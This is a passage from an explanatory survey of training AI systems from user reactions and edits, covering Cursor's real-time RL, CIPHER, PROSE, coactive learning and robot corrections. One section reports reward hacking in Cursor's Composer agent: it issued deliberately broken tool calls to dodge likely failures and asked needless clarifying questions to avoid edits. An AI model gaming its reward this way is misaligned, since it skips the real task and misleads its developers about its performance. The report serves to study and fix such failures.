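$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Training makes each accepted suggestion more probable and each rejected one less probable. The formula holds only if the suggestions come from the model being trained. After each update, the old logs come from a previous version of the model, so Cursor has to deploy the new version and collect new reactions from users. One such cycle took between one and a half and two hours. Dhaipule and colleagues had the same concern about stale post-edits, but a company with this much traffic can replace its data several times a day.

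In September 2025, Cursor announced a Tab model trained this way that makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same, as with GitHub's May release, and users benefited from fewer interruptions. At a starting acceptance rate of 30%, for example, unwanted suggestions would have fallen by about 30%. GitHub made the same trade-off again in November 2025, but notes that some developers want an assistant that makes more suggestions, so no single threshold will suit everyone.

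RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) is an open attempt to reproduce the method. The team modified an editor plugin to count pressing Tab as acceptance, and ten seconds without pressing it, or any other edit, as rejection. A slow reader would produce the same signal as someone who disliked the suggestion. They also note that a user sees only one suggestion at a time, which rules out methods that compare several answers to the same prompt, like the one Wang and colleagues used for their editing model. Because they had too few users, they used scores from another language model instead of human feedback. The score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, overtaking that of a model with 32 billion. This shows that the training loop works, but not that users would accept more of the model's suggestions.

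### Where the threshold should be

A 25% threshold is a choice, and the right value depends on how much time a suggestion saves or costs. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked this out for Copilot. Showing a suggestion costs the time it takes to check it. If the programmer accepts, they may still have to edit it, and if they reject it, they have to write the code themselves anyway. Under mild assumptions, a tool should hide any suggestion whose chance of acceptance is below

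$$p^* = \frac{\text{time to check it} + \text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code} - \text{time to edit the accepted suggestion}}$$

Suppose a suggestion appears at once and takes 5 seconds to check. Writing the code by hand would take 30 seconds and editing the suggestion would take 10, so the threshold is 5/(30 − 10), or 0.25. If the suggestion instead replaces two minutes of writing and takes 10 seconds to check and 20 to edit, the threshold falls to 10/(120 − 20), or 0.1. A long suggestion can therefore be worth showing even if the programmer will probably reject it.

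The formula depends on times that a tool can't observe directly. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict how long programmers spend checking a suggestion, but could explain only 13% of the variation, so they predicted only whether programmers would accept it. In logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft, a filter based on these predictions could have hidden about a quarter of the suggestions, 95% of which the programmers had rejected. They did not test whether the filter would have saved time.

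### Rewarding acceptance favors short suggestions

Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2022 against maximizing the acceptance rate. Splitting each suggestion in half and showing the halves one after the other would turn one acceptance into two without helping the user.

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a learned reward would have this bias. They trained a model on the Microsoft logs to predict acceptance from the code so far and the suggestion. For 164 Python problems with known solutions, they used the model to score every possible beginning of the solution, from the first token to the whole text. The whole solution is correct, so a good reward should score it highest. When the code so far already included a line or more of the solution, the highest-scoring beginning covered no more than a fifth of the text for more than 60 problems, and was only the first token for at least 40. Programmers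 are more likely to accept one word than seven lines, any of which could be wrong.

Nobody trained a code model on the reward, so this evidence is only about a ranking. The bias may also come partly from the data, since the predictor was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had selected for display.

GitHub later reported the same problem in *The road to better completions*, a post from October 2025. The company had originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many characters users accept and keep. A new model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

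A reward can also favor suggestions that are too long. During reinforcement learning, an early version of the new model wrote overly long suggestions padded with comments, which GitHub fixed by penalizing unnecessary comments. Counting retained characters might not have revealed the problem, because programmers have little reason to delete a harmless comment, and its characters add to the count.

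### Retraining an agent every five hours

Cursor has extended the method from Tab to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers usually train such agents in simulated programming environments. The person who directs the agent is harder to simulate than the computer, but Cursor can use its customers' reactions instead.

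Each cycle begins with billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current version. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's parameters, and tests the new version for unexpected regressions. If it passes, it replaces the old one. As of March 2026, the cycle took about five hours. The speed matters for the same reason as with Tab. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them.

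Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The agent's edits persisted in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor doesn't give the starting values, the number of users or the margins of error. If the 2.28% is a relative change, a starting rate of 60%, for example, would rise to about 61.4%. That is a small improvement, but a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day may accumulate many of them. The faster responses could also explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

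The method depends on users reacting quickly, and most respond within an hour of an edit. But Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with a person checking in only every few hours. Feedback would then be less frequent, but it would apply to a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

A model trained on a reward tends to raise it in ways its developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor describes two cases in Composer.

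In the first, Cursor had been discarding any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, presumably because such an example seemed to reveal little about the quality of its code. Composer began to produce broken tool calls on purpose on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example has no effect on training and so amounts to a reward of 0. Under the Tab reward, by comparison, an edit with a 10% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.15. Cursor deliberately set Tab's reward for silence at 0 because making no suggestion is often right, but with Composer, a data-cleaning rule had unintentionally given the same reward for avoiding the task. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples.

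In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward ever made it better to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor, which was monitoring how often Composer edited code, noticed the drop and changed the reward function until the rate was stable. It has not published the change in detail.

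Rewards based on retention are particularly at risk of encouraging needless questions. Retention is the fraction of the agent's code that users keep, so an agent can raise it by writing only the code it is surest of and asking about the rest. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite habit in the agents they studied. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users would probably welcome more questions than that, but retention doesn't measure how many they would want.

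Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in real use than in simulation, because users who are trying to get something done will object. They say each attempt then works like a bug report. This is plausible for failures that users notice and the reward accounts for. In both of Cursor's cases, however, the reward favored the bad behavior, and the company had to find and correct the flaw. Users' reactions offer even less protection against faults they don't see, such as the vulnerabilities in vibe-coded commits.

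### Habit and context

Acceptance also depends on who sees the suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 66,000 suggestions that 113 developers at a large technology company had accepted or rejected over six months. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted many before, if they received suggestions less often, or if acceptance was common in the project. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code made no meaningful difference.

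A model based on these results predicts acceptance before the suggestion appears. Its 12 inputs cover the developer's and the project's recent history and the editor version, and none describes the suggestion itself. The model was right 92% of the time on test data with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions.

The content of a suggestion may still matter. Jiang and colleagues note that the most important factor is probably whether the code matches the developer's intention, which their measures couldn't capture. In the Microsoft data, information about the suggestion improved predictions of acceptance. Mozannar and colleagues' model ranked an accepted suggestion above a rejected one 78% of the time with that information and 63% without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

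What the programmer is doing when a suggestion appears also matters. In an earlier study, Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own sessions and label what they were doing at each suggestion, such as thinking about their code or reading documentation. Knowing this raised the accuracy of predictions from 62% to 84%, but ordinary logs don't record it. Ziegler and colleagues found that American users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during working hours, but the difference came mostly from who was programming at those times. Users also accepted fewer suggestions when they worked outside their usual hours.

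Every reward therefore depends partly on the user. If one developer accepts 40% of suggestions and another accepts 10%, the simplified Tab reward for the same kind of suggestion averages 0.15 with the first and −0.15 with the second. Over hundreds of millions of requests, such differences partly average out if both developers receive similar suggestions, but not if developers who accept more suggestions also work on different code, such as small new projects. The model would then learn to make more suggestions in new projects, whether or not its suggestions are better there.

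## Treating edits as evidence of what a person prefers

A company that trains one model on everybody's reactions has to average over the differences between users, which an assistant writing for one person needs to learn. The assistant's model gains little by learning to reproduce a user's email about Friday's meeting, because the user will never send that email again. But if they cut "kindly" from the draft because they like short emails, that preference applies to every later email too.

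Gao and colleagues treat an edit as the visible effect of a latent preference and try to describe that preference in words, mostly for practical reasons. Fine-tuning a separate copy of a model for each of a million users would be expensive and could invalidate the safety testing done before release. A description like "short, direct requests" avoids both problems because it leaves the model unchanged. Users can also read and correct the description, which they couldn't do with changes to billions of parameters.

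People don't always know what they want, so asking them may give an assistant the wrong answer. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, had 50 people make 750 choices between pairs of situations, choosing the one where they would rather have help with a draft. The effort of composing the text predicted their choices best, and urgency didn't predict them at all, although participants ranked urgency first when asked. Predictions based on participants' behavior were right 61.3% of the time, compared with 57.7% for predictions based on what they said. This gives some support to observing users over asking them, but the gap is small, and the study is about when people want a draft, not how they want it to read.

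### How CIPHER works

In PRELUDE, a framework from Gao and colleagues, the user supplies a context $x_t$ in round $t$. The assistant guesses a preference $f_t$ and writes a draft $y_t$. The user then edits the draft into $y'_t$ according to their true preference $f^\star_t$, which the assistant never sees. The assistant tries to keep the total edit distance over all rounds low. Gao and colleagues assume that a correct guess leads to the fewest edits.

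CIPHER is their algorithm for making the guess. Each round has five steps:

1. A small language model turns the new context into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. CIPHER then finds the $k$ earlier contexts with the most similar vectors.
2. If $k$ is more than 1, a large language model merges the descriptions saved with those contexts into one. If $k$ is 1, CIPHER uses the saved description as it stands.
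3. The model writes the draft with the description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER computes the edit distance.
5. If the distance exceeds a threshold $\delta$, the model compares the draft with the edited text and writes a new description that would explain the edit. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it has just used. In both cases it saves the description with the vector of the context.

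Without the threshold, a model that has to explain a very small edit will infer that the user has no preference. But the draft may have needed no changes because the description of the user's preferences was already right.

Suppose the user of the meeting email starts with an empty history, $k$ is 1 and the threshold is two words. CIPHER has no description to add, so the first draft is the one with "Please kindly confirm your attendance". The user's four word changes exceed the threshold, so the model writes an explanation, perhaps "short, direct requests without polite filler". A language model has an advantage here over the training losses in the earlier sections because it can identify the new day as a fact about one meeting and leave it out, although the algorithm doesn't guarantee that it will.

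A week later the user asks for an email about a deadline. CIPHER retrieves the only description it has, and the model writes, "The deadline is now Monday. Please confirm." The user changes only one word, Monday to Tuesday, so CIPHER saves the old description for this context too. Then the user asks for an email to a client they have never met, finds the draft too blunt, and adds a greeting and a line of thanks. This edit is above the threshold, so CIPHER creates a second description, "courteous, with a formal greeting". After that, CIPHER picks a description based on whether a new request looks more like the messages to colleagues or the message to the client.

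However, the threshold is crude. CIPHER would also ignore a change from "Hi" to "Dear" because it replaces only one word, even though that edit reveals more about the tone the user wants than correcting "Monday" to "Tuesday" does.

### Results with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarizing documents and on writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. The documents came from five sources for summaries and four for emails, and the user had a different preference for each source. For example, the user wanted movie reviews summarized as direct, concise questions and answers, and emails about personal problems written in an informal style with no closing. The assistant wasn't told which source a document came from.

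GPT-4 played the user. It first judged whether the draft satisfied the preference, and edited the draft only if it didn't. Without that first step, GPT-4 edited every draft, including those that already satisfied the preference. The table gives the total edit distance in tokens. MPNET and BERT are the models Gao and colleagues tried for comparing contexts.

| What the assistant used | Summaries | Emails |
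|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits as examples (MPNET) | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same examples, with a description inferred on the spot | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER, five similar contexts (MPNET) | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| CIPHER, five similar contexts (BERT) | 35,811 | 8,391 |
| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

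CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, using the better version for each task. An assistant given the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%. Using a single description of preferences for all documents made summaries worse than no learning, presumably because bullet points suit an encyclopedia article but not a story for children. Showing the model past edits instead took well over twice as many tokens as CIPHER.

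Gao and colleagues scored each description as correct if it was closer to the true preference for its source than to the preference for any other source. The versions of CIPHER were correct 48% to 57% of the time for summaries, where guessing would score 20%, and 36% to 49% of the time for emails, where guessing would score 25%. The version that saved the most editing on emails had the lowest accuracy on them, so this measure of accuracy is only loosely connected to the amount of editing.

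In a test with people, three participants edited a mix of summaries from CIPHER and from the assistant that knew the true preference. They changed 211 tokens in CIPHER's summaries and 98 in the others, and left 60% of CIPHER's summaries and 77% of the others unedited. Because Gao and colleagues had told the participants which preference to enforce, the test measured how well CIPHER's summaries fit a given description, not whether CIPHER could infer what an actual person likes.

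### PROSE and PLUME

In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) criticized the PRELUDE tasks before trying to improve on CIPHER. Four of the five summary preferences include "short", "brief", "concise" or a similar word, so a description of one source's preference can seem to match another's. Other preferences, such as "clear", match what a language model does by default. A draft that meets most of a preference may also pass the simulated user's check and be scored as needing no edits, so learning the rest would not improve the assistant's score.

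They also gave assistants different parts of the true preferences and checked whether drafts needed less editing when the description was more accurate. The correlation between accuracy and edit distance was only −0.43, partly because a model given the same preference twice can word its drafts very differently. Their last criticism is that a draft influences what its editor writes, which *PREDICT* (2024), an earlier version of the work, had already raised.

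In their replacement, PLUME, the simulated user writes its own summary or email from the same material instead of editing the assistant's draft, and the assistant learns by comparing the two texts. The preferences are more distinctive. For example, one user wants summaries of research papers in archaic language, as questions and answers, in the style of a podcast. The assistant is also told which user it is writing for, so it no longer has to infer this from the context. A language model scores how well each draft meets each part of the preference, from −2 for a clear contradiction to 2 for a clear match.

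A text that the user wrote alone shows their style without the model's influence but, like an independent translation, it also differs from the draft in places where the draft was fine. And someone whose assistant writes their emails has little reason to write them again from scratch. A tool could ask for older texts instead. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a tool that takes a short sample of a person's earlier writing, has GPT-4o reduce it to five descriptors, such as tone and formality, and adds these to later prompts.

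PROSE, the new algorithm, differs from CIPHER mainly in that it checks the preference descriptions it infers. It uses a description to write a new draft, compares the draft with the user's text and revises the description, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", has a language model score each part against the user's earlier texts, and drops parts with too little support. The table gives average scores over four language models. The last column rescales them so that 0 is the score of an assistant with no description and 100 is the score of one given the true preference.

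| What the assistant used | Score, −2 to 2 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| No description | −1.00 | 0 |
| CIPHER, one similar context | 0.14 | 40 |
| CIPHER's approach with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 | 61 |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73 |
| The user's earlier texts as examples | 1.37 | 84 |
| PROSE and the examples | 1.49 | 88 |
| The true preference | 1.83 | 100 |

PROSE's reported gain over CIPHER is 33 points on the rescaled measure. About 21 points come from better-worded prompts, which leaves 12 for the new procedure. Dropping unsupported parts of the description added less than 2 points. Giving the model its own draft along with the user's text, rather than the user's text alone, added about 4 points, so the contrast with the draft helps a little even when the user hasn't edited it.

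Plain examples did better on average than either kind of description. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, PROSE did slightly better than examples, and its descriptions used about a tenth as many prompt tokens. Examples worked best for preferences about form, such as writing in the style of a tweet, while PROSE worked best for tone, such as being sharply critical. Sixteen people compared the resulting texts, and they preferred PROSE combined with examples to CIPHER 92% of the time and to examples alone 69% of the time.

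PROSE's descriptions were less impressive. On a scale from 0 to 4, a language model rated their similarity to the true preference at 1.49, between "slightly" and "moderately" similar. A user who checked such a description would have much to correct, and the argument for written descriptions depends partly on users being willing to check and correct them.

### Fine-tuning and steering on the same tasks

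Misra and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CIPHER, returned to updating the model's parameters. They tested supervised fine-tuning and DPO on the PRELUDE tasks, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant. When the simulated user enforced every preference, the original model's drafts had an average edit cost of 0.95 for summaries and 0.51 for emails. Training with both losses combined lowered these averages to 0.21 and 0.34. The differences between methods were similar when a different model simulated the user in the final test.

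These figures aren't comparable with CIPHER's, because the models, the simulated users and especially the amount of data differ. Misra and colleagues trained on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails, while CIPHER had at most 200 rounds to learn from. At ten edits a day, one person would need more than five years to produce 20,000. Fine-tuning therefore suits preferences that many people share, like a company's house style, better than the habits of one user. The fine-tuned model also sometimes failed to apply the right preference. It summarized a research paper as questions and answers when the user wanted emojis and foreshadowing, and wrote ordinary prose when the user wanted questions and answers. With CIPHER, a user could at least read the preference description that led to such a mistake.

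A third option is to change the model's internal activations while it writes. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tried this with the preferences from PLUME in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They had a model write texts with and without a trait, such as a formal tone, and took the average difference in its activations. Adding this difference, called the steering vector, to the activations as the model writes should bring out the trait. They knew the true preferences, so their experiment tests only whether a model can follow them.

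Of 36 vectors, those for bullet points and formal tone were among the most effective, and those for rhymes and screenplays were among the least. Many were weaker when the model wrote PLUME's summaries and emails than when it answered short questions. Combining vectors weakened them further, a serious limitation because most of PLUME's users have four preferences at once. Both models in the study were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

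CIPHER is still used as a baseline, and it can work without edits. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) adapts it to researchers' choices between pairs of papers. The adapted version writes a note after each of 15 choices and retrieves the five most relevant notes to predict the next choice.

### People in place of the simulated user

Almost all of these results depend on a language model imitating a person. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with human participants and with simulated ones. GPT-4o summarized short Wikipedia articles, and the user edited each summary for an audience such as young children watching television or busy managers. They compared three algorithms. The first did not personalize. The second put the last five pairs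 of drafts and edited texts into the prompt as examples. The third, called rolling preferences, kept a written list of inferred preferences and updated it after every edit. Because each user had only one audience, none of the algorithms needed CIPHER's search for similar contexts.

With GPT-4o as the user, both learning algorithms beat the one without personalization after a single edit, but they didn't improve further over the rest of the 20 summaries. Summaries for managers didn't show the overall gain, apparently because the summaries GPT-4o writes by default are already close to the ones it writes for managers.

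For the experiment with people, Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 participants, 64 of whom finished. They excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged, since they assumed that a summary written without knowledge of the audience always needed editing. That left 30 people with ten summaries each.

Summaries based on rolling preferences needed significantly less editing by the end, while those based on examples and those without personalization did not. Gröner and Chiou read the edits from the rolling-preferences group and found that all eight people seemed to have just cut sentences, with little or no rewording. The rolling-preferences algorithm takes an extra step to infer preferences, so its users had to wait longer for each summary. The waiting may have tired them out, or made the more conscientious ones quit and left those who put in little effort.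 Either would make the edits smaller without making the summaries better. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither learning algorithm helped, the opposite of what the simulation had suggested.

The edited texts for children show how differently the two kinds of user behaved.

| Edited summaries for children | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 157 | 88 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.66 | 0.75 |
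| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 76.8 | 63.6 |

The difference in vocabulary is partly due to length, since longer texts repeat more words. The other two figures suggest that GPT-4o rewrote each summary thoroughly to simplify it, while people often only shortened it. According to Gröner and Chiou, the simulated users' styles were more extreme and more consistent than people's. That makes them easy to infer and explains why one example was enough.

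People's edits also showed that the written descriptions could be too vague. The rolling list correctly recorded that a participant had shortened the summary significantly, but the following summaries were no shorter because the note didn't give the length before or after. In the meeting email example, "prefers short emails" could fail in the same way, while "two sentences at most" would work.

The experiment is too small and too simplified to show that CIPHER or PROSE would fail with people. The groups had between 8 and 13 members, participants were told not to spend too long on each summary, and their ratings of the drafts correlated only weakly with how much they edited. They also wrote for an audience someone else had chosen, so they weren't expressing their own preferences. But the results are a good reason to expect less from these algorithms in real use than the 31% and 73% in simulation.

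### Writers with a style of their own

For *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people write texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. The participants wrote some texts alone and edited drafts from an OpenAI model for others. The researchers compared the texts using a separate model trained to recognize authors by their style.

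Editing moved the drafts more towards each participant's own style than towards the other participants' styles. So edits contain information about the individual, which any method of inferring preferences needs. One participant changed "cozy" to "comfortable", others switched to British spelling or added religious language, and even apparent typos made the texts more like the participants' own writing. A description such as "informal and concise" would miss most of these details.

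The edited texts still stayed closer to the model's style than to what the same people wrote alone, so even a perfect account of the edits would describe only part of how someone writes. Users may not want a model to learn the rest, because participants rated their edited texts as just as true to their style as those they wrote alone. They also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the edited texts, even though they had supplied the details for the drafts. An algorithm that infers preferences from edits has to separate these corrections from changes of style.

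One way to find out why someone made an edit is to ask right away. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email assistant that prompts users for the reason after an edit and saves it with the old wording, the new wording, the recipient and the occasion. When the user later selects a similar passage, a "Quick Fix" button offers a similar revision. The idea came partly from interviews, including one with a participant who always replaced "I hope this message finds you well" with their own greeting and wished the software would remember.

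Yao and colleagues compared the assistant with Google's Gemini and Gmail in a study with 16 people. Participants rated the assistant's emails 5.81 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for the Google tools, and finished later emails 42% faster when they could reuse what they had saved. The assistant also let them save settings for types of recipient and situation, so the saved edits account for only part of the improvement. Users have to explain each edit they save, which is more work than CIPHER requires, but the stored reason is their own instead of a model's guess.

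A personalized assistant may also reduce editing for reasons unrelated to how well it fits the user. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), people who wrote with an assistant that drew on highlights from their reading made 588 edits on average, compared with 1,847 for people with an ordinary assistant. This is a large improvement on the measure that CIPHER minimizes. But the personalized group also relied more on the AI's text, wrote shorter drafts, and reported less autonomy and ownership of the result. Writing time did not differ significantly between the groups.

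## When an edit improves the text only partly

People often stop editing once a text is good enough. The user who edited the meeting email cut "kindly" and "your attendance", but they might have preferred "Meeting moved to Friday. Please confirm." if they had thought of it. A model that imitates the edited email therefore learns to write merely acceptable emails. Training on the draft and the edit as a pair teaches the model only that the edit is better than the draft, which is true even if a better version exists.

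Imitation requires $y'$ to be close to the best possible answer, while comparison requires only that it be better than $y$. Which method suits an edit record depends on how close people's edits usually come to that best answer, and researchers make opposite assumptions about this.

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code completion model at Tencent on the code programmers finally wrote. They argue that programmers are responsible for the result and so keep working until the code is right, which makes the final code a "gold standard". Their software waits until the programmer has left the place where the model made a suggestion, then collects the code there. A larger model trims this code to one short step, which becomes a target for supervised fine-tuning. Over five months, the acceptance rate inside the company rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, the rate was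 37.6% for the new model and 25.0% for one trained on ordinary code data.

These are large gains, but Dong and colleagues didn't train a model on pairs of suggestions and final code, so the gains don't show that imitation is the best use of the records. They also concede that the final code may be a temporary "compromise", such as a quick hack, and expect this to matter more as models improve. Code at least has to run, but an email doesn't have to pass any similar test, so a user can send one that is still mediocre.

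### Coactive learning

The opposite assumption has a theory of its own. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, describe a system that presents a result, receives a slightly better one from the user, and learns from the difference. Their examples include corrections to machine translations and clicks on search results. They measure the quality of an edit by the share of the possible improvement it achieves:

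$$r(x,y') - r(x,y) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(r(x,y^*) - r(x,y)\big) - \xi$$

Here $r$ is the value of a text to the user, which is hidden from the system, and $y^*$ is the best possible text. If the draft is worth 4, the edited text 5.5 and the best text 10, the edit gains 1.5 of a possible 6, so $\alpha$ is 0.25. The slack $\xi$ is zero for edits that meet the condition and positive for those that gain less or make the text worse.

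The system scores each candidate text as $w \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of numbers that describe the text and $w$ is a list of weights. It presents the candidate with the highest score and updates the weights after the user's edit:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t, y'_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t)$$

Suppose $\phi$ records the number of words in an email and the number of times "kindly" appears. The draft is (11, 1) and the edited email is (8, 0). If all weights start at zero, the update sets them to −3 per word and −1 per "kindly". The edited email then scores −24, but a six-word version without "kindly" scores −18, so the system now ranks highest of the three a text that the user never wrote and might like better. Imitation would have trained the system to produce the eight-word email.

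The same weights would rank an empty email highest, with a score of 0. In coactive learning this problem is temporary, because the user would add words back and the weights would move the other way. A developer who trains once on stored records gets no such correction and needs something like the penalty in DPO that keeps the model near its starting point.

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a limit on the average regret, which is how much worse the presented texts are than the best ones:

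$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r(x_t,y^*_t) - r(x_t,y_t)\big) \;\le\; \frac{2R\,\|w_*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t$$

$T$ is the number of rounds, $R$ is the greatest possible length of $\phi$, and $w_*$ contains the user's true weights. If every edit meets the condition, the second term vanishes and the first shrinks towards zero, so the system's texts eventually become almost as good as the best ones, even though nobody has shown it one of those. Partial edits only slow this improvement. With $\alpha$ at 0.25 instead of 1, the same guarantee takes 16 times as many rounds. Edits that keep failing the condition are a more serious problem, because their average slack doesn't shrink with time.

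In the proof, each update increases the product $w \cdot w_*$ by the true gain of the edit, $r(x,y') - r(x,y)$. The system presented $y$ because it scored highest under the current weights, so the update has no positive component along $w$, and the squared length of $w$ grows by at most $4R^2$ per round. After $T$ rounds, the length is at most $2R\sqrt{T}$. The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the total gain from all edits is at most $2R\,\|w_*\|\sqrt{T}$. Each edit closed at least a share $\alpha$ of the gap to the best output, so dividing by $\alpha$ and $T$ gives the result.

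Better feedback can't improve the general rate at which average regret falls. Shivaswamy and Joachims construct a case in which the user returns the best answer every time, yet no algorithm's average regret falls faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$.

They also tested the central assumption in a study of 16 students using Google. They moved the results a student had clicked to the top of the list, and five assessors judged the relevance of the results. The new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the remaining rankings were unchanged. The clicks were reliable even for students who saw the top ten results in reverse order.

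### Correcting a robot's path

People can also edit a robot's planned path as they would a draft, correcting one point at a time. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied coactive learning to a robot at a grocery checkout. The longer study, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), gives an example in which the robot plans to move a knife too close to a flower, and the user takes hold of the arm and shifts one point of the path. Demonstrating the whole path would be much harder, since the user would have to set every joint of the arm at every moment. Users could also pick a better path from several on a screen.

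Jain and colleagues compared their coactive learning algorithm with one that treats each correction as the best possible path. Experts rated 3,400 paths from 1 to 5, and each algorithm's score was the rating of the path it chose divided by the rating of the best path available. Averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, coactive learning scored 0.89 on grocery tasks and 0.85 on household tasks. The other algorithm scored 0.45 and 0.54 because it accumulated corrections that contradicted one another. The two algorithms also update their weights differently, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large.

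Seven people then trained the robots on ten tasks each. They gave about five pieces of feedback per task, on average three choices from the list and two corrected points. On the grocery tasks this took 5.5 minutes. After this feedback, users rated the paths higher than those of a system trained on the experts' ratings.

Newer systems show the person the robot's plan before the robot carries it out. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) uses each human takeover both as an action to imitate and as the preferred action in a preference pair. It also applies that preference to the situations the robot had predicted it would reach next.

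*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to physical robots. The operator wears a headset that displays the next 1.5 seconds of planned motion and takes control when the plan looks wrong. The robot keeps planning in the background, and each rejected plan is paired with what the robot did over the same 1.5 seconds. The model learns to imitate only the original demonstrations, and the corrections are used only in comparisons. With five episodes of correction, the average success rate was 70.3% for one type of control model and 76.9% for another. HG-DAgger, an older method that imitates the corrections, reached 44.0% and 57.8%. However, the operators also stepped in before errors instead of after them, so the switch from imitation to comparison may explain only part of the gain.

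The time at which a person starts a correction is also informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's planned path. They treat the corrected path as better than the plan, but not necessarily the best possible. They also assume that, just before correcting the robot, the person thought its behavior was getting worse. Comparing the corrected path with the plan worked well for inferring the person's goal, and the timing worked well for predicting when people would intervene. Combining them worked well for both tasks, even for people who weren't in the training data. This is unusually good evidence because the corrections are real, although neither task shows whether a robot trained this way would need fewer corrections.

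*ChairNav* (2026) accounts for people's delay in reacting. Users of a motorized wheelchair took over from its navigation model 1,117 times, for about a second and a half on average. The researchers also applied each correction to the moments before the takeover, which turned one takeover into several preference pairs.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses people's corrections to determine which adjustments a robot tries and how large they are. The robot then finds the best adjustments by trial and error, with a reward for completing the task, rather than by imitation or comparison. A partial correction does little harm because it only limits the search. But the method needs a measurable outcome, which an email doesn't have.

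Edits to a language-model agent's plan mostly change that plan or later prompts. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems that let users revise the steps of a plan, a data-processing workflow or an exercise program. *DoubleAgents* (2025) also has a language model summarize each edit. If a user removes two people from a list of contacts but keeps the faculty members, the summary records this along with the stage of the task. For emails, the summary includes changes in style but not changes in content such as dates, so it would omit the new day in the meeting email. The agent's parameters stay the same, so the method is closer to CIPHER than to the robot experiments.

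### Small edits to a language model's drafts

*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to models whose scores are not simple weighted sums. Its bound replaces $2R\,\|w_*\|\sqrt{T}$ with the total error of the method that learns from the pairs. Nobody can calculate that error in advance for a large language model, so the result is more of a guide to design than a guarantee. The paper's algorithm, CoRLL, uses DPO and updates the model after each batch of edits, so users always edit drafts from a recent version.

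Tucker and colleagues simulated users by training an expert model for each task and having it rewrite only the end of each draft, either the last 5 or 10 tokens of a summary or the last 10 or 20 tokens of an assistant's answer. The quality of the drafts rose in every case, even with edits of five tokens. Tucker and colleagues expect models to learn more from real users' edits, because people would change the worst words instead of the last ones.

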